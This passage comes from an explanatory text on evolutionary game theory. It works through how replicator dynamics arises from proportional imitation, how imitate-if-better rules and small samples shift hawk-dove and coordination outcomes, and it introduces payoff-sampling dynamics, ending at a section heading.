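If 80 percent of matchers and half of mismatchers show heads at the start, then H = 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. Each share is at its most extreme when the other is one half, so both shares swing between 20 and 80 percent forever. A start closer to the middle gives a smaller loop, and very small loops take about 6.3 units of time. Each share averages one half over a loop, by the same argument as in rock-paper-scissors.

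The mixture is therefore stable but not asymptotically stable. After a small disturbance, the population stays near it but never returns to it. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the same holds for every zero-sum game between two populations that has an interior equilibrium. With three strategies on each side, the populations can follow paths more complicated than a loop while the conserved quantity stays constant, and a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the two sides have different payoffs can be chaotic.

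Szabó and Fáth distinguish three typical patterns when two populations have two strategies each:

- **Saddle:** the interior mixture is unstable, and almost every start leads to one of two strict equilibria. Hawk-dove and the joint project belong here.
- **Centre:** the populations circle the mixture forever, as in matching pennies.
- **Corner:** there is no interior mixture, and every interior start leads to the same strict equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is an example.

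The endless loops depend on the exact form of the equation. Maynard Smith preferred a version that divides each strategy's advantage by the average payoff in its population, with payoffs set so that the average is positive. In one population, the division changes only the speed. In two populations, the averages generally differ, so the division changes the populations' speeds by different amounts, which changes the paths. In games of pursuit like matching pennies, the populations then spiral in to the mixture. The hawk-dove mixture remains a saddle because the two averages are equal at x = y = g, so the division only rescales the eigenvalues.

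## How can learners who see only single payoffs follow the replicator equation?

The replicator equation contains expected payoffs, which nobody in the population sees. A population can still follow it when each member knows only what they earned in their last encounter and what one other person earned in theirs. Whether it does depends on how people copy each other.

### Copying in proportion to the gap

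Under proportional imitation, a person who gets a chance to revise their strategy compares their payoff with that of one randomly chosen member of the population. If the other person earned more, the reviser copies that person's strategy with probability equal to the difference divided by R, the highest possible payoff minus the lowest. Otherwise the reviser keeps their current strategy. The two payoffs come from separate encounters, usually with different opponents.

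In the hawk-dove game, let h be the realised payoff of the hawk in such a pair and d the realised payoff of the dove. Write [z]₊ for the positive part of z, which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A share (1 − x)x of revisers are doves who observe a hawk, and they switch with probability [h − d]₊/R. A share x(1 − x) are hawks who observe a dove, and they switch with probability [d − h]₊/R. These two shares are equal, so for given payoffs the net flow towards hawk is

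x(1 − x) ([h − d]₊ − [d − h]₊) / R.

At most one of the positive parts differs from zero. If h = 1.8 and d = 1, the bracket is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. If h = 0 and d = 1, it is 0 − 1 = −1. Either way the bracket equals the gap itself:

[h − d]₊ − [d − h]₊ = h − d.

The random payoffs now enter linearly, and the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Averaged over all encounters, h − d is therefore the hawks' expected payoff minus the doves', which is g − x. The mean dynamic is

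dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − x) / R,

the replicator equation at a constant fraction of its usual speed. Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, use the same step for a game with three strategies in which people compare their most recent payoffs.

If both people average k payoffs before comparing, the averages have the same expected values as single payoffs, and this rule still depends linearly on the gap between the two averages. The mean dynamic therefore has the same path and resting points for any k.

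### The four payoff pairs in hawk-dove

When g = 0.8, payoffs range from 0 to 1.8, so R = 1.8. The table lists every pair of payoffs that a hawk and a dove can have in a comparison when k = 1.

| Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Probability of the pair | Dove copies hawk | Hawk copies dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | (1 − x)² | 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | x(1 − x) | 1.6/1.8 = 0.89 | 0 |
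| 0 | 1 | x(1 − x) | 0 | 1/1.8 = 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.2 | x² | 0 | 0.2/1.8 = 0.11 |

Weighting each gap by its probability gives

0.8(1 − x)² + 1.6x(1 − x) − x(1 − x) − 0.2x² = 0.8 − x,

because the terms in x² cancel. Multiplying by x(1 − x)/1.8 recovers the equation above. Near the mixture the remaining distance halves about every 7.8 units of time, compared with 4.3 when R = 1.

At x = 0.8, dove's frequent small wins exactly offset hawk's rare large ones. A dove who observes a hawk switches with probability 0.04 × 0.44 + 0.16 × 0.89 = 0.16, and a hawk who observes a dove switches with the same probability, 0.16 × 0.56 + 0.64 × 0.11 = 0.16.

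So people keep switching at the equal-payoff point. In a population of 1,000 where each person revises once per unit of time, about 26 doves become hawks and about 26 hawks become doves per unit. With k = 2 the number falls to about 21 each way, and if everyone knew the expected payoffs, nobody would switch. Small samples don't change the average path, but they make a finite population fluctuate more around it.

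The cancellation needs three things. One is linearity, which we discuss below. Another is that both people's payoffs come from samples of the same size. Suppose revisers know their own strategy's expected payoff from long experience but see only one payoff of the person they observe. Then the gap a dove sees when looking at a hawk is no longer the mirror image of the gap a hawk sees when looking at a dove. Revisers respond to good results and ignore bad ones, so they favour the strategy whose payoffs vary more, which is hawk. With g = 0.8, the share of hawks settles at about 92 percent.

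The remaining requirement is that revisers copy another person's strategy. If they instead tried the other strategy once and switched with the same proportional probability, the flow out of dove would have weight 1 − x and the flow out of hawk weight x. These weights differ unless x is one half, so the positive parts wouldn't combine, and the share of hawks would settle at about 61 percent. The textbook chapter *Mean Dynamics* compares several such rules in a coordination game, with single payoffs and with expected payoffs. Of the rules it tabulates, only proportional imitation has the same equation in both cases.

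### Two other linear rules

Two other rules lead to the same equation and are simpler because they use only one payoff. Let M be the highest possible payoff, m the lowest, and R = M − m.

Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, credits the first rule to Josef Hofbauer. The reviser ignores their own payoff and copies the observed person with probability (other's payoff − m)/R. Doves who observe a hawk switch with probability (h − m)/R, and hawks who observe a dove switch with probability (d − m)/R. Subtracting the second probability from the first cancels m and leaves (h − d)/R.

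Under the other rule, which goes back to Jonas Björnerstedt and Jörgen Weibull, the reviser observes someone at random, ignores that person's payoff, and copies them with probability (M − own payoff)/R. A dove who observes a hawk switches with probability (M − d)/R, and a hawk who observes a dove switches with probability (M − h)/R, so the difference is again (h − d)/R. The better strategy spreads because its users are more content and leave it less often.

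The table shows the average probability of switching for someone who observes a user of the other strategy, with g = 0.8.

| Rule | Dove to hawk, x = 0.5 | Hawk to dove, x = 0.5 | Either way, x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Copy in proportion to the other's payoff | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Leave in proportion to one's own dissatisfaction | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

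At x = 0.5 the difference between the first two columns is 0.17 for every rule, so the share of hawks grows equally fast, but the number of people who switch varies widely. At x = 0.8, dissatisfied learners swap strategies five times as often as proportional imitators, with no effect on the shares. The advantage of the two rules without a positive part is that they don't need samples of equal size on the two sides.

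Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, prove the result for copying in proportion to the other's payoff when each payoff is a single random draw between 0 and 1. They also analyse a simple model of honey bees choosing a nest site. Each scout visits a site, forms a noisy estimate of its quality, and dances for a time proportional to that estimate. Other scouts adopt the site advertised by the first dance they meet. Better sites get more dancing, even though no bee compares two payoffs. The mean dynamic is the replicator equation divided by the population's average payoff, the version Maynard Smith preferred. Dividing by the average payoff changes only the speed of the dynamic.

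### Schlag's case for proportional imitation

Many copying rules look sensible, but *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996; journal version 1998) gives a reason to use a linear one. It derives proportional imitation from what a person with little information would want.

In Schlag's setting, each person repeatedly picks one of several actions. Each action's payoffs follow a fixed probability distribution between known limits, but nobody knows the distributions. Between rounds, each person observes the action and payoff of one other person, then forgets everything older. Schlag calls a rule improving if, whatever the distributions and whatever everyone is currently doing, it never lowers the expected payoff from one round to the next for a newcomer who takes over the action of a randomly chosen member of the population. Equivalently, the population's average expected payoff never falls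 when everybody uses the rule.

Under an improving rule, people either keep their own action or copy the one they observed. If a rule sometimes led them to any other action, it would lower the expected payoff in an environment where that action always yields the minimum and the actions they and the observed person used yield more.

Schlag proves that an imitative rule is improving exactly when the net tendency to switch is proportional to the payoff gap. If one person earned a with one action and another earned b with a different one, the probability that the first copies the second, minus the probability that the second copies the first, must equal a constant times b − a. The constant must be between 0 and 1/R, inclusive.

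The proof compares a safe action with a risky one. In the joint project from the previous section, with the share of joiners held fixed, working alone always pays 3, while joining pays 10 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Joining is better on average when q is above 0.3 and worse when q is below 0.3. An improving rule must push people towards joining in the first case and away from it in the second, so the pushes must balance at q = 0.3. There, a payoff of 10 comes up 30 percent of the time and a payoff of 0 comes up 70 percent of the time, so the push from seeing 10 must be 7/3 as strong as the push from seeing 0. This is the ratio of the gaps between those payoffs and the safe payoff, which are 7 and 3. Since the same must hold for every safe payoff and every pair of risky ones, the push must always be proportional to the gap. Proportional imitation meets this condition here because 0.3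 × 0.7 = 0.7 × 0.3. Copying whoever earned more fails it, since the push would be 0.3 towards joining and 0.7 away from it.

This leaves many improving rules, including never switching, which gains nothing. A rule's expected gain is proportional to its constant times the squared difference between the actions' expected payoffs, so the best rules have the largest constant, 1/R. All three rules in the table above have this constant. Schlag singles out proportional imitation because it is the only one of the best rules that never copies someone who did worse. It also involves the least switching and gives the smallest variance in the population's average payoff in the next round. The advantage of leaving in proportion to dissatisfaction is that it is the only one of the best rules that does not use the other person's payoff.

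How convincing this argument is depends on whether one accepts that a rule should do well in every possible environment. Someone who has reason to expect a particular kind of environment might accept losses in unlikely ones. Schlag concedes this, and also that a person with a better memory could do better. He presents the rule as a benchmark for people who know very little. When a learner observes two people instead of one, no rule is best in every environment. Schlag also reports that in experiments by Marcin Malawski, more than 30 percent of participants switched to actions other than the one they had just observed, which pure imitation rules out.

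In games, where payoffs depend on what others do, the guarantee behind "improving" holds only if the opponents' behaviour stays the same. In a population of doves with a few hawks, proportional imitators raise their expected payoffs by copying the hawks, given the current number of doves. As more of them do so, the average payoff falls from nearly 1 to 0.36.

### An elementary proof, and what a curved rule does

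Researchers long justified the link between imitation and the replicator equation with a 2005 proof by Arne Traulsen, Jens Christian Claussen and Christoph Hauert. The proof assumes that people compare average payoffs and sometimes copy those who earned less. In simulations, however, people often compare single payoffs and copy only those who earned more. Fontanari's *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) gives an elementary proof for that case, which he describes as not fully rigorous.

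The proof follows one person through one small time step and lists the ten ways they can end it using strategy A. An A user may not get to revise, or may revise and observe another A user. An A user may also observe a B user and stay with A, which covers four combinations of payoffs. A B user may observe an A user and switch, which covers four more. Adding up the probabilities gives a linear term in the payoff gaps plus two correction terms, which arise because people copy only better earners. In a large population, the probability that a given person uses A and has just earned a particular payoff equals the share of such people. The two corrections then cancel, leaving the linear term, which is the replicator equation. The proof also covers games played in groups, where a payoff depends on how many members use each strategy.

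Fontanari divides payoff gaps by the largest possible difference between a payoff to A and a payoff to B. In hawk-dove with g = 0.8, that difference is 1.6, the payoff to a hawk who met a dove minus the payoff to a dove who met a hawk. Dividing by 1.6 instead of R = 1.8 moves the population along the same path 12.5 percent faster.

If the probability of copying is a nonlinear function of the gap, the proof fails. Fontanari's example is the Fermi rule, which is popular in simulations. A reviser copies the observed person with probability

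1 / (1 + exp(−s · gap)),

where the gap is the other's payoff minus one's own, and s is a number that sets how strongly people respond. The probability is one half when the payoffs are equal and levels off towards 0 or 1 when they are far apart. A gap of 1.6 therefore counts for less than twice a gap of 0.8, and the hawks' rare large wins lose some of their weight. With single payoffs and g = 0.8, the share of hawks settles at about 76 percent when s = 1 and at about 59 percent when s = 5. When s is very small, the curve is almost a straight line over the relevant range, and the resting point is close to 80 percent.

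The Fermi rule's curve causes this distortion only when people compare sampled payoffs. If they compared expected payoffs, flows would balance exactly where the expected payoffs are equal, and in a game with two strategies only the speed would differ from the replicator equation.

### Payoffs without a ceiling

Linear copying is possible only if payoffs have known limits. The probability of copying is proportional to the payoff gap and can't exceed 1, so if the gap had no upper limit, the constant of proportionality would have to be zero and no one would ever copy.

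Learners who underestimate the range have a milder version of the problem. Suppose people divide gaps by 0.8, and so always copy when the gap is at least 0.8. In the hawk-dove game, three of the four payoff pairs then lead to certain copying, while the pair with a gap of 0.2 leads to copying with probability 0.25. The flows balance when (1 − x)² = 0.25x², so the share of hawks settles at two thirds. Overestimating the range is safe because it only slows everyone's learning.

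### Finite populations

As with other mean dynamics, the replicator equation is a good approximation for a large population over a limited time. Schlag proves this for learners who observe others at random. Soma and colleagues simulated swarms of scout bees choosing among ten nest sites. Swarms of 500 scouts followed the equation closely and settled on the best site, but small swarms often agreed on a worse one because early bad luck left the best site with no supporters.

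Under pure imitation, everyone in a finite population still eventually plays the same strategy. How soon this matters depends on whether the mean dynamic pulls the population back to the mixture, as it does in hawk-dove. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) studies a case where it doesn't. Citizens decide whether to commit a crime, and inspectors decide whether to pay the cost of an inspection. Both groups use proportional imitation with single payoffs, and citizens copy only citizens while inspectors copy only inspectors. Under the replicator equations, the two groups move around the mixed equilibrium in closed loops, much as in matching pennies.

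At that equilibrium the crime rate equals the cost of inspecting divided by the reward for catching a criminal, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect it. In a finite population, random fluctuations move the groups from one loop to another until one strategy dies out, and the penalty affects which one. In the simulations, crime was most likely to disappear when penalties were very high or barely above the gain from the crime, and most likely to take over when they were in between.

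### Whom people observe

The derivation also assumes that revisers observe a random member of the whole population. Bousseyroux and colleagues relax this by dividing the population into two groups. People play with members of both groups but copy only members of their own.

In hawk-dove, the overall share of hawks, x, still moves toward g, but the groups can end up with different shares. The odds of being a hawk grow at the same rate in both groups, proportional to g − x, so the ratio of the two odds never changes. If two equally large groups start with 50 and 20 percent hawks, and g = 0.8, they settle at about 90 and 70 percent. Hawks and doves then have equal expected payoffs, so neither group changes further.

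### Errors in observing payoffs

People may also misjudge what others earn. Proportional imitation still works if their errors are equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, provided the divisor is large enough to keep all probabilities below 1. These errors make the payoff gap noisier, as small samples do, and cancel in the same way.

Systematic errors are different. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*, study people who know their own payoff but see the other side's payoff shrunk or inflated by a fixed percentage. Let a be the fraction by which cooperators underestimate the payoff of defectors, and b the fraction by which defectors underestimate the payoff of cooperators. Negative values stand for overestimates. Their model uses average payoffs and a Fermi rule with such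 a weak response that it is practically linear. The share of cooperators then grows or shrinks with the sign of

(2 − b) × cooperators' payoff − (2 − a) × defectors' payoff.

If a and b are equal, the common factor changes only the speed. If they differ, the population balances at a point where the true payoffs are unequal.

In one of their examples, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, and an institution's rewards and fines together make cooperating worth 1.1 more. Since 1.1 exceeds the cost, cooperation should take over. But with a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, defectors underrate cooperation more than cooperators underrate defection. The population stops at 60 percent cooperators, even though a cooperator there actually earns 0.75 and a defector 0.65.

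The opposite imbalance can create a threshold. With a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and incentives of only 0.8, cooperation would die out if everyone saw payoffs correctly. With the errors, cooperation takes over if more than 67.5 percent of the population cooperates at the start.

If doves overestimate the hawks' payoffs by 10 percent and hawks see the doves' payoffs correctly, the same formula with g = 0.8 gives the balance condition 2.1 × 1.8(1 − x) = 2(1 − 0.8x), and the share of hawks in the hawk-dove mixture rises from 80 to about 82 percent. A larger sample would not correct this, because averaging more payoffs reduces noise but not a constant bias.

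## What changes when learners copy whoever earned more, however small the gap?

Proportional imitation requires people to know the range of possible payoffs and to switch with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. The imitate-if-better rule is simpler. A person who gets a chance to revise their strategy observes one randomly chosen member of the population and copies that member's strategy if the observed payoff is higher than their own. With sample size k, both people average k payoffs before the comparison.

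People make the same observations under both rules but respond to them differently. With g = 0.8, a hawk who earned 0 and observes a dove who earned 0.2 copies the dove with probability 0.11 under proportional imitation and with probability 1 under the imitate-if-better rule.

### One payoff on each side

Izquierdo and Izquierdo, in *Stochastic approximation to understand simple simulation models*, derived what the rule does in a hawk-dove game when k = 1. A hawk earns 0 against another hawk and 1 + g against a dove. Both of the dove's possible payoffs, 1 − g and 1, lie between these. So a hawk who met a dove earned more than any dove it is compared with, and a hawk who met another hawk earned less, regardless of whom the dove in the comparison met.

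A share x(1 − x) of revisers are doves who observe a hawk, and they switch with probability 1 − x. An equal share are hawks who observe a dove, and they switch with probability x. The mean dynamic is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − x) − x] = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

Any population that includes both strategies now ends with half hawks and half doves, whatever the value of g. At that mix, the expected payoffs of hawks and doves differ by g − 1/2. With g = 0.8, hawks earn 0.9 on average and doves 0.6, yet the share of hawks stays at one half, because half of the hawks have just earned nothing and will copy any dove they observe.

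Izquierdo and Izquierdo used the payoffs 0 and 3 for hawks and 1 and 2 for doves. These are double the payoffs of the g = 1/2 game, so the resting point in their example happens to be the equal-payoff point. But they used the numbers only to rank outcomes, and the ranking is the same for every g between 0 and 1.

The population stops changing when each strategy wins as many comparisons as it loses, but expected payoffs also depend on the size of the wins and losses. At x = 0.5 with g = 0.8, hawks win half of their comparisons with doves by 1.2 on average and lose the other half by 0.6 on average. At the equal-payoff point, x = 0.8, hawks win only 20 percent of these comparisons, so their share falls at 0.096 per unit of time.

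This distortion requires both the noise in single payoffs and the all-or-nothing response. Proportional imitators see the same noisy payoffs and still reach g. People who used the imitate-if-better rule with expected payoffs would also reach g under the equation in *Mean Dynamics*, because hawks would win every comparison below g and lose every one above it.

It also raises this population's average payoff. In the hawk-dove game the average is 1 − x², which is 0.75 at x = 0.5 and 0.36 at the equal-payoff point, x = 0.8. Hawks earn more than doves at x = 0.5, but both earn more than anyone does at x = 0.8.

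### Two and three payoffs on each side

When learners average several payoffs, a hawk's large wins can make up for its zeros. With g = 0.8 and k = 2, a dove's average is 0.2, 0.6 or 1, depending on whether it met no doves, one or two. The table shows how a hawk fares with each of its possible averages.

| Doves the hawk met | Hawk's average | Probability | Chance of beating a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
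| 0 | 0 | x² | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2x(1 − x) | 1 − (1 − x)² |
| 2 | 1.8 | (1 − x)² | 1 |

A hawk with an average of 0.9 loses only to a dove who met two doves, which happens with probability (1 − x)². A hawk's overall chance of winning a comparison is therefore

W(x) = (1 − x)² + 2x(1 − x)[1 − (1 − x)²].

Ties cannot occur with these payoffs, so the mean dynamic is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2W − 1). The population is at rest where W = 1/2, which occurs at x = 0.673, where the two terms of W are 0.107 and 0.393.

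With k = 3, a hawk's average is 0, 0.6, 1.2 or 1.8, and a dove's is 0.2, 0.47, 0.73 or 1. A hawk who met at least two doves always wins. A hawk who met one dove beats only doves who met at most one dove. This gives

W(x) = (1 − x)³ + 3x(1 − x)² + 3x²(1 − x)[x³ + 3x²(1 − x)],

which equals 1/2 at x = 0.761.

| Sample size k | Share of hawks at rest | Hawk's expected payoff | Dove's expected payoff | Population average |
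|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Equal-payoff point | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The close agreement at k = 3 is partly due to the choice of g. The rule responds only to the order of the averages, which small changes in g usually leave unchanged. With k = 3, every g between 2/3 and 1 gives the same resting point of 0.76, so when g = 0.95 the population stops 19 percentage points short of the equal-payoff point. With k = 2, the resting point is 0.67 for every g above 1/2, 0.33 for g between 1/3 and 1/2, and 0.29 for smaller values. The population can also overshoot. With g = 0.6 and k = 2, hawks settle above the equal-payoff point and earn less than doves. With larger samples, the resting point changes with g in smaller, more numerous steps.

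### Two populations and small populations

Izquierdo and Izquierdo also let hawks and doves from two separate populations meet, with each person copying only members of their own population. If x and y are the shares of hawks among buyers and sellers, the equations for k = 1 are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

The mixture is now at one half in each population and is again a saddle. As under the replicator equation, the population that starts with more hawks ends up all hawks and the other all doves. So in this game, ignoring the size of payoff gaps moves the mixture but does not change which population ends up better off. Even with only three people in each population and equal numbers of hawks at the start, one population ends up all hawks and the other all doves 97 percent of the time.

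In a single finite population, the doves eventually disappear. Hawks can't disappear, because a lone hawk always meets a dove, earns the highest payoff and so never copies anyone. Izquierdo and Izquierdo calculated the probability that the doves are gone within 100 steps if one person revises at each step and half of the people start as hawks. It is 0.46 in a population of 6 and 0.006 in a population of 12.

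### A moved boundary in coordination games

For two strategies A and B, let a and b be A's payoffs against A and B, and let c and d be B's payoffs against A and B. Izquierdo and Izquierdo's general equation for k = 1 is x(1 − x) times

sign(a − c) x² + sign(b − d)(1 − x)² + [sign(b − c) + sign(a − d)] x(1 − x),

where sign is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Four payoffs can be ordered in only a limited number of ways, so the possible resting points are few. Loginov lists them all. An interior resting point of a game with two strategies can only be at 0.29, 0.38, 0.5, 0.62 or 0.71, whatever the payoffs.

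In the joint project, where joining pays 10 or 0 and working alone always pays 3, the formula gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1),

so the boundary between the two outcomes lies at 0.5, where the replicator equation puts it at 0.3. A population with 40 percent joiners shows the difference. Joiners earn 4 on average and loners 3, and under proportional imitation everyone would end up joining and earning 10. But 60 percent of joiners have just earned nothing, and under the imitate-if-better rule they copy any loner they observe. The share of joiners falls from the start, and the population ends with everyone working alone.

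The boundary can move much further. In Sigmund's game where an A player loses 100 against a B player, A takes over under the replicator equation only if more than 98 percent of players start with A. Under the imitate-if-better rule with single payoffs, more than half is enough, because a loss of 100 has the same effect as any other lost comparison. At 60 percent A players, the average payoff is −38.8 for A and 0.4 for B, but A still spreads.

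Larger samples do not move the boundary steadily towards the right place. In the joint project, a joiner whose partner joined once averages 5 over two attempts and 3.3 over three, both more than a loner's 3. Over four attempts, one success averages only 2.5, which is less than the loner's 3. The boundary is therefore 0.29 for k = 2, 0.21 for k = 3 and 0.39 for k = 4. With k = 3, a population that starts with 25 percent joiners ends with everyone joining, even though joining at first pays less than working alone.

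Loginov concludes from cases like these that resting points under the rule need not be Nash equilibria, and that a strategy's share of the population can shrink while the strategy earns more than the population average.

### Which results survive

Strict equilibria remain asymptotically stable. Suppose a share x of the population, the residents, plays the equilibrium strategy, and a deviant observes a resident. With probability x², both met residents in their last encounters, and the resident earned more, by the definition of a strict equilibrium. If x² is above 1/2, residents earn more in most comparisons, whatever happens in the other cases. This explains Loginov's bound, under which the population always returns to a strict equilibrium when more than 1/√2 (about 71 percent) of its members play it. For some games, the boundary is exactly 1/√2.

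Loginov also proves that the rule eliminates any strategy dominated by another pure strategy, meaning one that earns more against every opponent. Anyone who would copy a user of the dominated strategy would also copy a user of the better strategy who had met the same opponent, and direct comparisons between the two also favour the better one. The ratio of the better strategy's share to the dominated one's therefore grows without limit.

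The result doesn't extend to strategies that only a mixture dominates. Suppose strategy 2 is safe and always pays 2. Strategy 1 pays 4 against strategy 3 and 1 against anything else, while strategy 3 pays 1 against itself and 4 against anything else. An equal mixture of strategies 1 and 3 averages 2.5 whatever the opponent does, so it dominates the safe strategy. Under the replicator equation the safe strategy dies out, because √(x₁x₃)/x₂, where xᵢ is the share of strategy i, grows at the rate 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Under the imitate-if-better rule with single payoffs, the share of strategy 3 goes to one half. Strategies 1 and 3 then each pay more than 2 exactly half of the time, and the safe strategy survives.

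Whether a dominated strategy dies out also depends on other details of how people imitate. According to *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022), even a strategy dominated by another pure strategy can survive under some imitation rules in which people compare expected payoffs, rather than noisy samples, and switch only to better strategies.

If a game has only two payoff values, the imitate-if-better rule with k = 1 gives the replicator equation again, up to a constant speed. Every gap between unequal payoffs then has the same size, so counting wins and adding up gaps give proportional results. The contract game, where every payoff is 1 or 0, is an example. Loginov notes that the two equations can also agree by coincidence, as in hawk-dove when g = 1/2.

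In rock-paper-scissors, replicator dynamics has three possible long-run outcomes, depending on whether a win gains more than, less than, or as much as a loss takes away. When learners compare single payoffs and copy whoever earned more, only the ranking of win, tie and loss matters. Loginov shows that the population then moves in closed loops around equal shares, whatever the sizes of the win and loss, as long as the game treats the three strategies alike.

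When wins and losses differ between strategies, the ranking of these payoffs determines how the population behaves under the imitate-if-better rule. In one of Loginov's games, rock wins 3 and loses 3, another strategy wins 2 and loses 2, and the remaining one wins 1 and loses 1. The product of the wins equals the product of the losses, so the replicator equation predicts closed loops, but under the imitate-if-better rule small disturbances grow at a rate of 1/27 per unit of time. In another game with equal products, the population circles under both rules, but around different points. Rock's share at the centre of the loops is 0.25 under the imitate-if-better rule and 0.20 under the replicator equation, where the centre is the point at which all strategies earn the same payoff.

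### When wins are votes

Comparing only ranks makes sense when payoffs have no common unit. In *Evolution of Behavioral Rules via Context-based Imitation*, Urbano and Wang (2023) study people who use one general rule of behaviour in several kinds of situation and compare results only with others who faced the same kind. They show that if people never copy someone who did no better, and respond only to rankings, they must use a version of the imitate-if-better rule, perhaps with a different switching probability for each kind of situation.

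Under the rule's basic form, how the population changes depends on how often each behaviour does better than each of the others. One behaviour takes over from every interior start exactly when, against each of the others, the situations in which it does better occur more often than those in which it does worse.

Majority comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose shopkeepers choose among methods A, B and C, and three kinds of week are equally common. From best to worst, the methods rank A, B, C in one kind of week; B, C, A in another; and C, A, B in the last. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two kinds of week out of three. Urbano and Wang find that when there are three behaviours and no stable outcome, each behaviour's share repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero and to one. Proportional imitators avoid such cycles because their comparisons depend on the average gap between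 two methods, and averages always form a consistent order. In Urbano and Wang's model, proportional imitation is the only type of rule that guarantees convergence in every environment, though its scale may differ between kinds of situation.

### Games played before each reproduction event

In biology, payoffs affect how many offspring an individual has, and a short life with few encounters corresponds to a small sample. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez vary the number of games between reproduction events in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*. In their model, s randomly chosen pairs play, one after another. One individual, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, then reproduces, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. Payoffs return to zero and the cycle starts again. Since s counts games in the whole population, with 100 individuals and s = 100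 each plays two games on average.

When s = 1, only the two individuals who just played can reproduce. If both use the same strategy, the offspring uses it too, whatever they earned. Payoffs therefore matter only when a user of A meets a user of B, and A then reproduces with probability b/(b + c), where b is A's payoff and c is B's. In a large population, A's share changes at a rate proportional to

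x² + 2x(1 − x) · b/(b + c) − x = x(1 − x)(b − c)/(b + c).

The strategy that does better in mixed encounters takes over from any starting mix. In the hawk-dove game, b = 1 + g for hawks and c = 1 − g for doves, so the right-hand side is g x(1 − x). Hawks take over because their low payoff against other hawks no longer affects the outcome. The imitate-if-better rule errs in the other direction at g = 0.8, since it depends on that low payoff but ignores the size of the hawks' gains.

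Roca and colleagues' snowdrift game is almost exactly this case. Its payoffs are those of the hawk-dove game with g = 0.8, except that two hawks earn 0.01 each instead of 0. With 100 individuals and s = 100, the population stays for a long time near 81 percent hawks, as the replicator equation predicts. With s = 10, it lingers at a somewhat higher share of hawks. With s = 5, no mixture lasts, and the population drifts towards all hawks.

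The model can even favour a dominated strategy. In their harmony game, cooperators earn 1 against a cooperator and 0.25 against a defector, while defectors earn 0.75 and 0.01. Cooperating is better against either opponent, but a defector earns more than the cooperator it meets. With s = 1, defectors take over from almost every start, whereas the imitate-if-better rule would eliminate them. *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*, a longer review by the same researchers, reports that cooperation returns quickly as s rises, and that by about s = 10 the results match the replicator equation in populations of 10, 100 or 1,000.

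The stag hunt needs far more games per reproduction event (s). Stag hunters earn 1 against each other and 0.01 against a hare hunter, while hare hunters earn 0.8 against a stag hunter and 0.2 against each other. When s is large, stag hunting takes over if more than 49 percent of the population starts as stag hunters. As s falls, this threshold rises towards 100 percent, and at s = 1 hare hunting takes over from almost any starting mix. The threshold returns to 49 percent only at about s = 100.

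When s is small, most individuals never play and so have no chance to reproduce. Roca and colleagues tested whether this alone explains these effects by giving everyone a baseline chance of reproducing. When the baseline contributed about as much as the games, the boundary in the stag hunt moved less, but still clearly. With a baseline ten times as large, reproduction was nearly random for every s.

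Playing fewer games does not favour the worse outcome in every model. The review describes earlier work by economists on coordination games where rare random changes of strategy decide which equilibrium the population reaches in the long run. When everyone plays everyone before revising, the population tends to settle on the safer equilibrium. Robson and Vega-Redondo found that it settles on the better-paying one when each person plays a single partner before revising, though Miękisz later showed that this depends on population size and on how common the random changes are.

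## What happens when learners try every strategy and keep the one that paid best?

Learners who try every strategy themselves can adopt one that nobody else is using, which imitators cannot do. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) gives the example of a newcomer to a town who needs a route to work. The newcomer knows the roads but not the traffic, so they drive each road once or a few times, then keep to the one that was best on average. They may miss the best road by bad luck, for example if a baseball game jams it on the day they try it. Once they settle on a route, their car adds to the traffic that later newcomers meet.

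Learners who use payoff sampling try every strategy k times, where k is the sample size, and adopt the one with the highest average payoff. They don't need to know that they are playing a game.

A population state is an S(k) equilibrium if each strategy's share equals the probability that this strategy wins the test. New learners then choose strategies in the same proportions as the people already there, so the shares stay put. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that every symmetric game has at least one such equilibrium, but they don't model how a population gets there. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, supplies the dynamics:

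dxᵢ/dt = wᵢ(x) − xᵢ

Here wᵢ(x), the inflow, is the probability that strategy i wins the test when the population state is x.

The inflow has no factor xᵢ, which is the main difference from imitation. A population of doves never changes if its members only copy each other. If they test both strategies in the hawk-dove game with g = 0.8, everyone who revises finds that hawk earns 1.8 and dove earns 1, and becomes a hawk. With k = 1, hawks make up 43 percent of the population after one unit of time. A population of hawks doesn't last either, since a lone dove earns 0.2 and the hawks earn 0. Every state with a single strategy is a resting point under imitation, but Osborne and Rubinstein show that under payoff sampling with k = 1 and random tie-breaking, only the strict equilibria among them are. A finite population also can't lose a strategy for good under payoff sampling, whereas a population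 of imitators eventually does.

### Hawk-dove with one, two and three trials

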